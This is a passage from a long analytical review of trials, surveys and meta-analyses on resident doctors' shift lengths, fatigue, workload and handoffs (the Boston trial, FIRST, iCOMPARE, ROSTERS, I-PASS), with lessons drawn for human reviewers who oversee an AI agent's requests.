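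Fewer residents under flexible rules than under standard rules reported leaving during an operation (7.0% against 13.2%) or handing over patients with active problems (32.0% against 46.3%). The two groups were about equally satisfied with their education. Slightly more residents under flexible rules were unhappy with their well-being (14.9% against 12.0%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

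Surgical complications may be a poor measure of interns' work. The limit applied mainly to interns, most of whom spend less than half their time in the operating room, and senior surgeons supervise the operations. FIRST therefore supports the claim that surgical patients came to no large harm under looser rules, but it is much weaker evidence about how well tired interns judged patients on the ward at night.

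### Deaths among medical patients

The iCOMPARE trial addressed the same question in internal medicine, where interns do more of the daily care. It ran in 63 programmes in 2015 and 2016. Shea, Silber and colleagues (2018) describe the design in *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*. Flexible programmes could drop the 16-hour limit for interns, the 24-plus-4-hour limit for other residents, and the required rest between shifts. These programmes kept the 80-hour week, one day off in seven, and at most one night on call in three.

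The researchers left out hospitals with few residents per bed, because changing residents' schedules there could hardly affect patients, and hospitals in New York State, where the law fixed doctors' hours. That left 179 eligible programmes, of which 63 agreed to take part. A programme in the flexible group could keep short shifts if its director preferred them, so the trial compared policies rather than hours worked. Shea and colleagues liken it to a drug trial that compares prescriptions regardless of whether patients take the pills.

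The main outcome was the death rate within 30 days of admission among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mostly covers people over 65. Penn Medicine, whose researchers led the trial, considered the use of Medicare claims a strength because they record deaths after discharge as well as in hospital. Because some hospitals have sicker patients, the researchers compared each programme's death rate with its own rate a year earlier.

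Mortality went from 12.6% to 12.5% in flexible programmes and from 12.7% to 12.2% in standard programmes, so flexible programmes improved by 0.4 percentage points less. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for this difference was 0.93 percentage points, narrowly within the margin of one point. Readmissions within seven days, a set of complications and Medicare payments also stayed within their margins, but readmissions within 30 days and long hospital stays did not. For those two outcomes, the trial could not rule out a worsening larger than the researchers had agreed to accept, though this does not show that flexible rules did harm.

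Basner and colleagues ran a companion study of sleep and alertness among 398 interns at 12 of the programmes, who wore wrist monitors for 14 days. HealthDay (2019) reported that interns slept 6.85 hours a day under flexible rules and 7.03 under standard ones. The gap of about ten minutes met the margin of half an hour, but narrowly, as Soon puts the lower confidence limit at 27 minutes. On a brief version of the psychomotor vigilance task, interns under flexible rules had fewer lapses, 5.3 against 5.7. But the result was also compatible with up to 1.6 more lapses, which exceeds the margin of one, so the study did not establish that they were as alert as interns under standard rules.

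### The argument over one percentage point

From the published figures, an approximate two-sided 95% interval for the difference in mortality runs from 0.2 points in favour of flexible rules to 1.0 points against them. The interval includes no difference, but most of it is on the unfavourable side. The data therefore don't support the firm conclusion, in an editorial that accompanied the results, that flexible hours do "not result in higher patient mortality".

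Landrigan and Charles Czeisler, a sleep researcher who had also worked on the Boston trial, objected in a letter to the journal in 2019. Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues repeated in *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (2020) that the trial's statistical power was "suboptimal". Power is the chance that a trial will reach a clear answer if its designers' assumptions are correct, and in a noninferiority trial it depends heavily on the margin. A wide margin is easier to meet but allows more harm. One percentage point on a death rate of about 12% is a relative increase of 8%, or ten extra deaths for every 1,000 patients, which few people would knowingly accept.

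The designers could not easily have chosen a much smaller margin. They expected the year-to-year change in a programme's death rate to vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With a 5% chance of wrongly declaring noninferiority and 80% power, the number of programmes needed in each group is approximately

2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 1.5² ÷ margin²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that match those two probabilities. A margin of one point needs about 28 programmes per group, close to the 29 in the protocol. A margin of half a point needs about 111 per group, or 222 in all, and only 179 were eligible in the whole country. The objection is therefore right about what the result can show, but it is partly a complaint about the limits of counting deaths.

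An intern's mistake also usually leads to a death only through several intermediate steps. As an invented example, if interns' errors caused one death in twenty and long shifts made those errors 36% more common, mortality would rise from 12% to about 12.2%, well inside the margin. The same increase in errors would add a full percentage point only if interns' errors caused nearly a quarter of all deaths.

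The Boston trial had the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Serious errors across the two units were 22% more common on the long schedule, but preventable injuries were about equally common on both. The trial had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in injuries from interns' errors, so this is weak evidence that the schedule did not affect injuries. A plausible reason that injuries did not rise with errors is that nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors caught about half of the interns' serious errors before they reached a patient. A reviewer at an approval gate may have nobody to catch her errors, and if so, the rate of errors is a better guide to her situation than the rate of deaths.

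The same dilution hides any benefit from continuity of care. Far fewer residents under FIRST's flexible rules reported handing over patients with active problems, but deaths and complications did not visibly differ. If the trial was too insensitive to detect harm from tiredness, it also cannot show that handoffs are harmless.

The two iCOMPARE groups also differed by only ten minutes of sleep a day, whereas interns in Boston gained about 50 minutes from the shorter schedule. Both iCOMPARE groups had the same cap on weekly hours, and flexible programmes did not have to use long shifts. Results from other trials are mixed, and Daitch and colleagues list several in which residents on shorter shifts were no less tired. Limits on shift length seem to help only if they lead people to sleep more.

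### Six children's units

Landrigan, Czeisler and others from the Boston group returned to observing doctors at work in the ROSTERS trial (Randomized Order Safety Trial Evaluating Resident-Physician Schedules), which they ran in six paediatric intensive care units across the United States from 2013 to 2017. They expected shorter shifts to reduce errors again. They studied residents in their second year or later because the national rules for interns were changing.

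Each unit used both schedules, one after the other. It had four months to get used to the first schedule and then collected data for eight months. It then switched and did the same again, so its two sets of data came from the same months of the year. The researchers paired the units and randomly chose which one in each pair would start with long shifts. On the long schedule, every third or fourth shift lasted 24 hours or more. On the short schedule, residents typically worked a night, had about 24 hours off, and then worked two or three day shifts.

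The units did not follow the short schedule perfectly. *Medical shift work*, a narrative review, reports that 73% of working hours on it fell in shifts of 16 hours or less, against 38% on the long schedule. Even so, Barger, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Effects on Resident Work Hours, Sleep Duration, and Work Experience*, found that residents averaged 61.9 working hours a week on the short schedule, against 68.4 on the long one. They slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1, or about 33 minutes more a day. Residents slept less than four hours in 25% of 24-hour periods on the long schedule and 9% on the short one.

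Rahman, Sullivan and Barger (2021), in *Extended Work Shifts and Neurobehavioral Performance in Resident-Physicians*, analysed data from 294 of the residents, who took the ten-minute vigilance task and rated their own sleepiness. Residents had significantly fewer attention lapses and were significantly less sleepy on the short schedule.

Yet residents on the short schedule made more serious errors. Observers watched residents for 72,102 hours, over twelve times as long as in Boston. Landrigan and colleagues counted 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on short shifts and 79.0 on long ones, a raw difference of 23%. After adjusting for differences between units and between the two halves of the trial, they found 53% more errors on short shifts (relative risk 1.53, 95% confidence interval 1.37 to 1.72). Errors by all staff rose by a similar proportion.

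The observers in this trial also knew the schedules, but any bias towards the researchers' own hypothesis would have worked against this finding. The finding is therefore harder to dismiss than if opponents of short shifts had produced it.

The average combines very different results from individual hospitals. Errors were 5.90 times as common on the short schedule as on the long one at one unit, 2.38 times at another, 1.51 times at a third and 0.24 times at a fourth. The other two units had no clear difference. The schedule change alone is unlikely to explain both a nearly sixfold increase at one unit and a three-quarters reduction at another. Each unit's two schedules were compared across different years, so new observers, new supervisors or a change in equipment could also have contributed.

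The narrow confidence interval around 1.53 applies to these six units taken together and does not predict the result at a seventh. If each unit counts equally, and the two without a clear difference count as exactly 1, the average relative risk is about 1.3, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 4. Another hospital could therefore reasonably expect anything from a large drop in risk to about four times the risk.

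### More sleep and more errors

The four trials differ in what they changed as well as in what they measured:

| Trial | Extra sleep per day with shorter shifts or standard rules | Patients per doctor | Main outcome | Result with shorter shifts or standard rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 50 minutes | held steady | errors that interns made | 26% lower |
| FIRST | no figure | no figure | deaths and serious complications | about the same |
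| iCOMPARE | 10 minutes | no figure | deaths within 30 days | about the same |
| ROSTERS | 33 minutes | up 31% | errors that residents made | 53% higher |

The two national trials measured distant outcomes and produced only small differences in sleep, which can explain their results. Neither factor explains why the Boston and ROSTERS trials conflict, since similar researchers counted similar errors in similar units, and residents in both trials slept more on the shorter shifts.

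Handoffs are an obvious possible explanation for the additional errors on the short schedule in ROSTERS. On the long schedule, some patients kept the same resident overnight because that resident was working an extended shift, while on the short schedule every patient got a new resident in the evening. Landrigan and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because handoffs increased at all six units but errors rose at only three, and because errors had fallen in Boston despite additional handoffs. They also compared the units' handoff procedures and found no pattern that matched the results.

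Their argument weakens the case against handoffs but doesn't refute it. Whether a unit can safely handle more handoffs could depend on how well it does them, and written procedures may be a poor guide to what residents actually do in the evening. The Boston teams all had the same template and the same hour of overlap, but only some of them signed out properly every evening. Six units are also too few to show anything but a very strong pattern.

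The evidence for workload is better. The average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 on the long schedule to 8.8 on the short one, whereas in Boston a fourth intern had kept it steady. The ROSTERS units arranged their own staffing, and shorter weeks explain only part of the increase, because residents' hours fell by just a tenth. Serious errors rose from 79.0 to 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days. Multiplying these rates by the average number of patients gives a rough estimate of 0.53 serious errors per resident per day on the long schedule and 0.85 on the short one. That is an increase of about 60%, compared with a 31% increase in patients.

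Errors rose in the three units that started with the most patients per resident and fell in the unit that started with the fewest. According to Brigham and Women's Hospital, residents at one unit began with four or five patients each and those at another with ten. Czeisler thought a further 25% took the busiest residents to "a breaking point".

Landrigan and colleagues then tried to estimate what the short schedule would have done if workload had not changed. The estimate depended on how they entered workload into the statistical model. When they treated it as a continuous number, the relative risk was 0.54, or 46% fewer errors on short shifts, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.85. The relative risk was 0.74 when they sorted workload into four groups, and 1.32, or 32% more errors, when they used three.

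These results are unstable partly because the trial had very little information to separate workload from everything else. The researchers calculated patients per resident once for each combination of unit and schedule, which gives twelve values. The main model has an intercept, five terms to distinguish the six units, one each for period and schedule, and two for workload. That makes ten coefficients for twelve combinations, and more hours of observation on the wards would not change either number. Small changes in how the model treats workload can therefore produce large changes in the apparent effect of the schedule.

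In the model, the effect of the schedule also varied with workload. If short shifts help residents with five patients and harm those with ten, no single adjusted figure describes both groups. Estimating the effect for a resident with seven patients then requires knowing the shape of the curve that relates effect to workload, and twelve values are too few to establish it.

The adjustment has a further problem that even a much larger trial would not fix. Researchers normally adjust for differences that exist before treatment begins, such as patients' ages, but here the new schedule itself caused most of the increase in workload. The unadjusted 1.53 estimates what happened when these units shortened shifts and staffed them as they did. The adjusted figures are meant to estimate what would have happened with enough residents to keep workload constant, but ROSTERS did not randomly assign any unit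 to have that many residents. Busy units may also differ in other ways, such as how closely senior doctors supervise, and the model could attribute the effects of those differences to workload.

Even so, workload is the most convincing explanation. It fits the improvement in Boston, the rise in errors among better-rested residents in ROSTERS, and the differences between the ROSTERS units. But researchers arrived at it by looking at the data after an unexpected result, and FIRST and iCOMPARE can't be used to check it. A proper test would compare four groups of units, one for each combination of long or short shifts with or without extra staff, and none of the four trials did this.

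## Surveys and hospital records on long shifts and duty-hour limits

ROSTERS covered only six units, and the two national trials measured outcomes distantly related to an intern's decisions. Researchers can survey thousands of doctors about their own mistakes, and hospital records cover millions of patients. But nobody assigned these doctors' schedules at random, so any other differences between long and short shifts can distort the results.

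### Each intern as her own comparison

*Impact of Extended-Duration Shifts on Medical Errors, Adverse Events, and Attentional Failures* (Barger, Ayas and colleagues, 2006) reports on monthly surveys of American interns in 2002 and 2003, just before the first national duty-hour limits took effect. The 2,737 participants submitted 17,003 monthly reports on their hours, sleep, extended shifts and errors. Their extended shifts lasted 32 hours on average.

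| Extended shifts in the month | Average working week | Sleep in the month | Months with a serious error blamed on fatigue | Odds ratio, errors blamed on fatigue | Odds ratio, other serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 hours | 179 hours | 3.8% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 64.8 hours | 177 hours | 9.8% | 3.5 | 1.05 |
| 5 or more | 79.3 hours | 165 hours | 16% | 7.5 | 1.4 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 7.5 does not mean that errors were 7.5 times as common. The raw share of months with a fatigue-related error rose about fourfold. The odds ratios are higher partly because they compare each intern's months with the same intern's other months.

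The survey's main strength is that it compares each intern with herself in different months. This removes the effects of age, sex, specialty and traits that stay much the same from month to month, such as how careful she is and how readily she admits mistakes. It also makes the low response rate less of a concern. Fewer than one in five of the invited interns volunteered, but even if they were unusually worried about long hours, they would have had to report differently in different months to produce the result.

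The design cannot remove differences between months. An intern who worked six extended shifts in a month was probably in intensive care or on a busy ward, while one who worked none may have been in dermatology, where there are fewer chances to harm anyone. Barger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only months on hospital wards, but they report exactly the same odds ratios and confidence intervals as for the full sample. The check is hard to rely on because a smaller sample would almost never give identical intervals, and the repeated figures may be a copying mistake.

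The interval of 7.2 to 7.8 around 7.5 is also too narrow. Fewer than 190 of the months without extended shifts included a fatigue-related error, and chance variation in that number alone would give an interval of roughly 6.5 to 8.7.

### Asking tired people whether tiredness was to blame

The survey asked interns whether they believed that sleep deprivation or fatigue had caused them to make a significant medical error, and whether they had made any significant errors for other reasons. Neither question defined "significant".

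Szklo-Coxe (2006), in *Are Residents' Extended Shifts Associated With Adverse Events?*, objected that this wording could inflate the result. An intern who has just worked five 32-hour shifts knows she is tired, and she may blame a mistake on fatigue because the question mentions it. After an easier month, she might blame the same mistake on inexperience. The experiments on short nights found that people judge their own impairment poorly, so there is little reason to trust either answer.

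Longer hours also give people more time to make mistakes. Osborne and Parshuram call this the exposure effect and complain that most research on doctors' hours ignores it. Interns' weeks were 17% longer in months with one to four extended shifts, and 43% longer in months with five or more, than in months with none. The odds of an error that they did not blame on fatigue rose by 5% and about 40% respectively. Extra time at work could explain all of that increase, but not a fourfold rise in the errors they did blame on fatigue.

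The second question also helps to test the objection. If interns had made the same mistakes every month and merely blamed fatigue more often after long shifts, they should have reported fewer other errors in those months, but they reported slightly more. Relabelling is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although a question that mentions fatigue could prompt tired interns to remember errors they would otherwise forget.

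In months with one to four extended shifts, interns' total sleep fell by less than three hours, or about six minutes a day, yet their odds of a fatigue-related error more than tripled. The harm may have come from single nights without sleep, which would not show up in a monthly total. That would fit the laboratory results. Alternatively, interns may have blamed fatigue because they remembered the long shift. The survey supports the claim that extended shifts lead to more errors, but the estimate of 7.5 is probably too high.

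If a company asked its reviewers which of their bad approvals were due to tiredness, their answers would have the same bias. The company could still use the stronger part of this design by comparing each reviewer's errors on long and short shifts and having someone else decide what counts as an error.

### The drive home

*Extended Work Shifts and the Risk of Motor Vehicle Crashes among Interns* (Barger, Cade and colleagues, 2005) examined car crashes reported by the same interns. It again compared each intern with herself, this time on journeys home from work. Interns had 58 crashes in 54,121 journeys after extended shifts and 73 in 180,289 after shorter ones. The odds ratio was 2.3 for crashes (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 3.3) and 5.9 for near misses.

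Interns are much less likely to be wrong about whether they crashed a car than about why they made a medical error. The researchers also asked for proof of crashes and obtained it for 82% of them, though they accepted written descriptions as well as police reports and repair bills. Reports of near misses depend more on the driver's impression, and the odds ratio for near misses was more than twice that for crashes. Similarly, in the survey of medical errors, the largest increase was in the outcome that required the most judgement from the intern.

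Interns might have been more inclined to fill in the survey after a crash, so the researchers checked for this bias using the schedules that interns had reported at the start of the year, before any crash. Each extended shift scheduled per month raised the monthly rate of crashes on the way home by 16%. Daitch and colleagues cite a later comparison in which interns had 24% fewer crashes after the 16-hour limit took effect.

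Driving home is a better test of fatigue than ward work in one respect, because it doesn't depend on knowledge of a patient, which can be lost at a handoff. It also requires watching for rare events over a long period, much like following an agent's log. The result gives employers a separate reason to avoid very long shifts, because reviewers may be in danger when they drive home afterward.

### Before and after the 16-hour limit

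In *National improvements in resident physician-reported patient safety*, Weaver, Landrigan and colleagues (2022) compared interns from 2002 to 2007 with interns from 2014 to 2017, when the 16-hour limit was in force. Their analysis covers 14,796 interns and 78,101 months of patient care. Extended shifts fell from 4.0 a month to 0.2, and the working week shortened from 71 hours to 62. Time on patient care hardly changed, at about 50 hours a week. Interns slept about 16 minutes more a night.

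After adjusting for age, sex, specialty, type of hospital and hours of patient care, the researchers estimated that the risk of reporting a significant error in a given month was 32% lower under the limit. The risk of reporting an error that harmed a patient was 34% lower, and for errors that led to a death it was 63% lower. The raw rates, in errors per intern per year, fell by less in most categories:

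| | 2002–2007 | 2014–2017 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors blamed on fatigue | 2.54 | 2.18 | 0.86 |
| Other errors | 1.70 | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Harmful errors blamed on fatigue | 0.141 | 0.109 | 0.77 |
| Other harmful errors | 0.170 | 0.115 | 0.68 |
| Fatal errors, all causes | 0.068 | 0.026 | 0.38 |

Errors that interns blamed on fatigue fell no more than other errors did, and harmful errors blamed on fatigue fell less than other harmful errors. In 2006 the same team took the much steeper rise in fatigue-related errors than in other errors as evidence that long shifts, not busier months, were responsible. By the same reasoning, an equal fall in both kinds suggests that something other than rest improved between 2007 and 2014. Alternatively, interns may be unable to tell which of their errors come from fatigue. In that case the equal fall doesn't count against the 2022 result, but the 2006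 result loses one of its main pieces of evidence.

Several things other than the limit could have changed. The surveys have no data for 2008 to 2013, so we can't tell whether errors dropped in 2011 or had been falling for years. They also recruited 9% of interns in the first period and 18% in the second. Weaver and colleagues reply that most studies found no general fall in medical harm over these years, though they cite one that did.

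The wording of the question may also have differed between the two periods. Weaver and colleagues write that it was the same in both, and quote a neutral version that asks about errors first and fatigue afterwards. But the paper on the first year of the survey, 2002 to 2003, quotes the two separate questions described above. If some interns in the earlier period answered a question that named fatigue, part of the change could come from the difference in wording.

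The survey helps separate the effects of long shifts from those of long weeks, which the Boston trial could not do. The comparison group was interns who worked no extended shifts and at most 80 hours a week. Interns who stayed within 80 hours but worked at least one extended shift were more likely to report an error, with an adjusted ratio of 1.86. The ratio was 2.18 for those who exceeded 80 hours without any extended shifts, and 3.07 for those who exceeded 80 hours and worked at least one extended shift.

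Some of the apparent effect of long shifts may be an effect of long weeks, because interns with an extended shift probably worked more hours a week than those without, even when both stayed under 80. Weekly hours mattered well below that limit. Interns who worked 60 to 70 hours had a ratio of 1.82 compared with those who worked 60 or fewer. This is a reason to limit reviewers' weekly hours as well as their shift length, although few reviewers are likely to work 60 hours a week.

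If the limit caused the fall in errors, errors should have risen again after longer shifts returned in 2017. According to Harvard Medical School, the team planned to test this by surveying residents from 2020 to 2023. Those years include the pandemic, which will make the results harder to interpret.

### Deaths in hospitals with and without residents

Other researchers looked for an effect on deaths. Kevin Volpp and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used hospitals with few or no residents as a comparison, since rules on residents' hours could hardly affect them. Without this comparison, they could have credited the reform with the effects of other improvements in medicine over the same years. The reform may have helped if deaths fell further where residents did more of the work, but it probably made little difference if they fell by the same amount everywhere.

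The group's first two studies, published in 2007, covered the two years after the 2003 limits. AHRQ PSNet's *Mortality among patients in VA hospitals*, a summary from a US government patient-safety agency, reports that by the second year deaths in veterans' hospitals had fallen among patients with four common medical conditions, but not among surgical patients. The fall was largest in hospitals with larger residency programmes. The companion study found no significant change in deaths among Medicare patients, even though it analysed more than 8 million admissions, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Mortality among hospitalized Medicare beneficiaries* (2011).

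*Teaching Hospital Five-Year Mortality Trends in the Wake of Duty Hour Reforms* (Volpp, Small and colleagues, 2013) followed Medicare patients for five years. The researchers found no consistent change in the first three years. By the fifth, the odds of death had fallen more in hospitals with many residents than in others, with odds ratios of 0.87 for medical patients and 0.91 for surgical ones. The researchers were unsure whether to credit the reform. Their method assumes that deaths in both kinds of hospital would have followed the same trend without it, which becomes less believable each year. A benefit from more sleep should have appeared before the fourth year, unless hospitals were slow to comply or needed time to learn how to run shorter shifts.

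*Association of the 2011 ACGME Resident Duty Hour Reforms With Mortality* (Patel, Volpp and colleagues, 2014) used 6.4 million Medicare admissions to 3,104 hospitals to compare the first year of the 16-hour limit with the two years before it. The odds ratio for death was 1.00 for medical patients (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.03) and 0.99 for surgical patients (0.94 to 1.04). The 2011 reform also required closer supervision by senior doctors, so these figures reflect both changes.

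This result and the interns' reports of far fewer fatal errors could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Weaver and colleagues estimated 0.042 fewer fatal errors per intern per year. If each intern helps look after 300 patients a year (an invented figure), that is about 0.14 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. In the hospitals with the most residents, 11.8% of medical patients died within 30 days. At that rate, the interval that Patel and colleagues report allows for from about four fewer deaths per 1,000 to three more. The effect interns reported would be far too small to detect in the Medicare data.

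The mortality studies are better evidence against critics' prediction that more handoffs would harm patients, since no large rise in deaths followed either reform.

### Surgeons after a night's work

Duty-hour limits in the United States do not apply to surgeons who have finished training, so some operate during the day after working at night. Govindarajan and colleagues (2015) studied about 39,000 patients in Ontario who had planned daytime procedures. They matched each patient whose surgeon had treated someone after midnight with a patient who had the same procedure from the same surgeon after a night off. About 22% of patients in both groups died, had a complication or returned to hospital within 30 days.

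This design compares each surgeon with herself, as the interns' survey did, but its outcomes come from records and don't depend on anyone's explanation of a mistake. It measures fatigue poorly, because a surgeon who saw one patient at half past midnight and then slept until seven counts as having worked at night. In 2009 Rothschild and colleagues examined how long surgeons and obstetricians in Boston could have slept. They too found little difference overall. But after a night's work, complications followed 6.2% of procedures when the doctor had had six hours or less available for sleep, and 3.4% when the doctor had had more.

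Experienced surgeons can also postpone a planned operation if they feel unfit, and they work standing up, among colleagues. A reviewer working alone through a queue at 5 a.m. has much less to keep her alert, so the Ontario result may not apply to her.

### Why the pooled studies disagree with the trials

In a 2025 review, Daitch and colleagues pooled 25 studies of deaths within 30 days. Among studies that cut shifts to 16 hours or less, the odds ratio for death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.89). In the randomized trials, the risk ratio was 1.02 (interval 1.00 to 1.05).

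The first figure implies an implausibly large benefit. If 12% of patients die when residents work long shifts, an odds ratio of 0.84 means 10.3% die when they work short ones. Long shifts would then have caused about one death in seven, even though senior doctors and nurses check much of what residents do.

Time trends are the most likely explanation. Most of the pooled studies compare earlier patients with later ones, and the review used raw published counts without adjustment. Patel and colleagues found that in hospitals with no residents, the share of surgical patients who died fell from 3.06% to 2.84% in two years, an odds ratio of 0.93. A simple before-and-after comparison of those hospitals would have led researchers to attribute a 7% reduction in the odds of death to a rule that did not apply there. At that pace, the odds ratio would reach 0.84 in under five years. Patel's study is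 one of the 25, so its raw counts may have added an apparent benefit to the average even though its adjusted analysis found none.

When the reviewers dropped eleven studies that covered more than five years, the odds ratio for non-surgical patients rose from 0.89 to 1.00, which supports this explanation. They also point out that the direction of the effect was the same in every publication period, but steadily improving medicine would produce that pattern too.

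A company that shortens its reviewers' shifts could be misled in the same way if it compares bad approvals before and after the change. It will probably have switched in the meantime to a newer agent that submits fewer bad requests or less obvious ones. Keeping some reviewers on the old schedule for the same months would give it a fairer comparison.

The studies also disagree with each other. I², which estimates the share of variation between results that is beyond what chance would produce, was 98%, and it was still 73% after the reviewers removed the eleven long studies. Very large studies raise I², because even small differences between them exceed chance. Still, the review combines surgical and medical patients, several countries, and limits of 24, 16 and 13 hours, with different staffing in each place. As with the six ROSTERS units, the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

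The review does not state which schedule the trials' figure of 1.02 favours. The two trials appear to be FIRST and iCOMPARE. Dividing iCOMPARE's death rate under flexible rules by its rate under standard ones gives 1.02. The pooled ratio may therefore have longer shifts in the numerator, the reverse of the 0.84. If so, the trials very slightly favour shorter shifts, and the gap between the two kinds of evidence is a little narrower than it looks. An effect of 2% is small in either direction.

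Daitch and colleagues' review omits the main result of ROSTERS, a 53% rise in serious errors on shorter shifts. The trial does appear to be the only randomized study in a pooled estimate of complications among non-surgical patients, where the odds ratio with shorter shifts was 1.20 (0.90 to 1.60). But on serious medical errors in intensive care, Daitch and colleagues write that two randomized trials and a cohort study linked shorter shifts to fewer errors. For the two trials, they cite the Boston study and the ROSTERS companion paper on attention and sleepiness. Their account of this outcome is wrong on the most important point, because greater alertness in ROSTERS did not mean fewer errors.

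Because of the omission, readers also miss the best evidence on workload, although the reviewers discuss staffing elsewhere. They report that some Israeli hospitals that had shortened their shifts went back to 24 hours because they did not have enough residents, money or supervisors.

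## Studies of handoffs between shifts

None of the studies of doctors' hours could isolate the effect of the extra handoffs that shorter shifts require. Other researchers have studied handoffs directly. Some compared patients whose usual doctor was on duty with patients in the care of a stand-in. Others trained doctors to hand over better and counted errors before and after the training. A German group randomly assigned surgical patients to a change of anaesthetist partway through the operation.

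### What a handoff has to carry

A doctor coming on duty needs to know how each patient is doing, what still has to be done, what could go wrong, and which decisions are now hers.

People often lose information about the state of a case when they summarize it. For example, a patient who has needed more oxygen every hour since noon might be described as "on oxygen, stable". People also leave out what they assume the other person knows. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units* (2025), nursing staff said they saw the same patients so often that they didn't think they needed to pass everything on.

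Passing on pending actions and special instructions depends on someone remembering them at a busy time of day. One technician in the dialysis study said that staff forget to pass things on when a shift is hectic or short-staffed. Another described a case in which nobody had told a second-shift colleague that a patient was on dialysis without heparin, a drug that stops blood from clotting in the machine.

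Plans for what might go wrong are easy to omit from a handoff because nothing has gone wrong yet. In *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution*, a trainee recalled a handoff that left out a patient's code status (whether to attempt resuscitation), which caused confusion when the patient became unstable overnight. Another trainee wanted every handoff to list "Things NOT to change overnight".

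A handoff can pass on the facts without making clear who is responsible for acting on them. For example, two doctors may both know that a test result is due, and each may assume that the other will look it up.

*Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap* (Cooper and Kamdar, 2010) describes a hospital case in which a plan was not passed on to the anaesthetist who needed it. A 61-year-old man had a thin drainage tube in his spine after surgery, and it stretched instead of coming out when an anaesthetist pulled on it. The anaesthetist and a neurosurgeon agreed that any further attempt should be made under general anaesthesia, and both wrote this in the chart. All five anaesthetists on duty the next morning discussed the plan. But the case was delayed until the evening, when a different anaesthetist was on call. She saw "Spinal Drain Removal" on the schedule and asked the head anaesthetist if she could take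 the case. The head anaesthetist said yes without mentioning the plan. She pulled on the tube while the patient was awake. The tube broke, and the neurosurgeon had to operate to remove the rest.

The chart contained everything she needed, but she didn't open it because the job sounded routine. Similarly, the colleague who takes over at seven can find the change to the billing system in the agent's log, but only if something prompts him to look.

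Losses can also add up over successive handoffs. Suppose each handoff has a 95% chance of passing on a fact that nobody has written down. After five days with one handoff a day, there is a 77% chance that the person on duty knows it. With three handoffs a day, the chance is 46%. The real decline would probably be slower, because people who know the fact return for later shifts and can restore what a colleague left out.

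### Patients under a stand-in

*Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?* (Petersen, Brennan and colleagues, 1994) studied all 3,146 patients admitted to the medical wards of one teaching hospital over four months. Doctors confidentially reported complications of treatment that lengthened a patient's stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. Three specialists confirmed 124 of these complications and judged 54 of them potentially preventable.

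A doctor from another team was covering the patient in 14 of the 54 preventable cases (26%), compared with 12% of similar patients who had no such complication. After adjustment for other risks, including how ill the patients were, the odds of preventable harm were 6.1 times as high when another team was covering. The 95% confidence interval is wide (1.4 to 26.7) because there were so few cases.

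Patients covered by another team usually face other risks too. According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (2024), doctors on night duty have more patients and less supervision than during the day, and most of the patients are unfamiliar to them. The doctors may also be tired. The odds ratio could therefore reflect workload, supervision and the time of night as well as missing information.

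Petersen's group later tested a computerized sign-out, a shared list of each patient's condition, problems, recent test results, resuscitation status, allergies and outstanding tasks. Murff and Bates, in *Information Transfer*, report that the odds ratio for cover by another team was 5.2 before the change (confidence interval 1.5 to 18.2) and 1.5 afterwards (0.2 to 9.0). The second ratio is not significantly different from 1 or from the first ratio (P ≈ 0.3 for the difference between the two ratios).

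The other results also make it hard to credit the sign-out with the improvement. Complications of all kinds fell from 3.94% of patients to 2.38%, and preventable ones fell from 1.72% to 1.23%. By subtraction, unpreventable complications fell from 2.22% to 1.15%. A better sign-out should mainly reduce preventable complications, yet these fell by 28% while unpreventable ones fell by nearly half. Doctors may have reported a smaller share of complications. When the researchers checked 250 charts at random, they found eight preventable complications that nobody had reported. At that rate, about 120 would have gone unreported among all 3,747 patients, two or three times the number that doctors reported.

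In a stronger test, University of Washington researchers randomly assigned 14 resident teams to periods with and without a computerized sign-out system. The system saved residents time, but they reported no significant difference in how often care departed from the plan while another doctor was covering.

Later studies also failed to repeat the 1994 result. Fletcher, Singh and Schapira (2016), in *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events*, followed patients at three sites and found no relationship between changes of resident and harm. O'Leary, Turner and Christensen (2015), in *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events*, found none for transfers between hospitalists, fully trained doctors who specialize in hospital patients. Handoffs may have improved in those twenty years, or the original estimate may have been too high, since an odds ratio based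 on 14 patients could easily be several times too large.

### I-PASS in nine hospitals

The best-known programme for improving handoffs is I-PASS, whose developers included Landrigan and Rothschild from the 2004 Boston trial. Its name lists what a handoff should contain:

- **I**llness severity is how sick the patient is, which tells the next doctor whom to watch most closely.
- **P**atient summary covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan.
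- **A**ction list is what the next doctor has to do.
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans cover what might go wrong and how to respond.
- **S**ynthesis by receiver means that the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes before leaving.

The researchers gave a handoff credit for its action list only if the list named the tasks or stated that there were none, because a blank could mean either that there was nothing to do or that someone had forgotten to fill it in. They scored contingency plans the same way.

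*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of I-PASS on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. None of the hospitals had a standard handoff before. Each collected data for six months, introduced the programme over the next six, and then collected data for another six months, at the same time of year as the first period. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, and could study a computer module. Senior doctors watched them hand over and gave feedback. The hospitals also put up posters and built the format into their written handoff documents.

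A research nurse at each hospital checked charts, orders and incident reports for errors five days a week, and asked nurses and residents about others. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing which period it came from. They agreed 70% of the time before discussing their differences. The count included both harmless and serious errors.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
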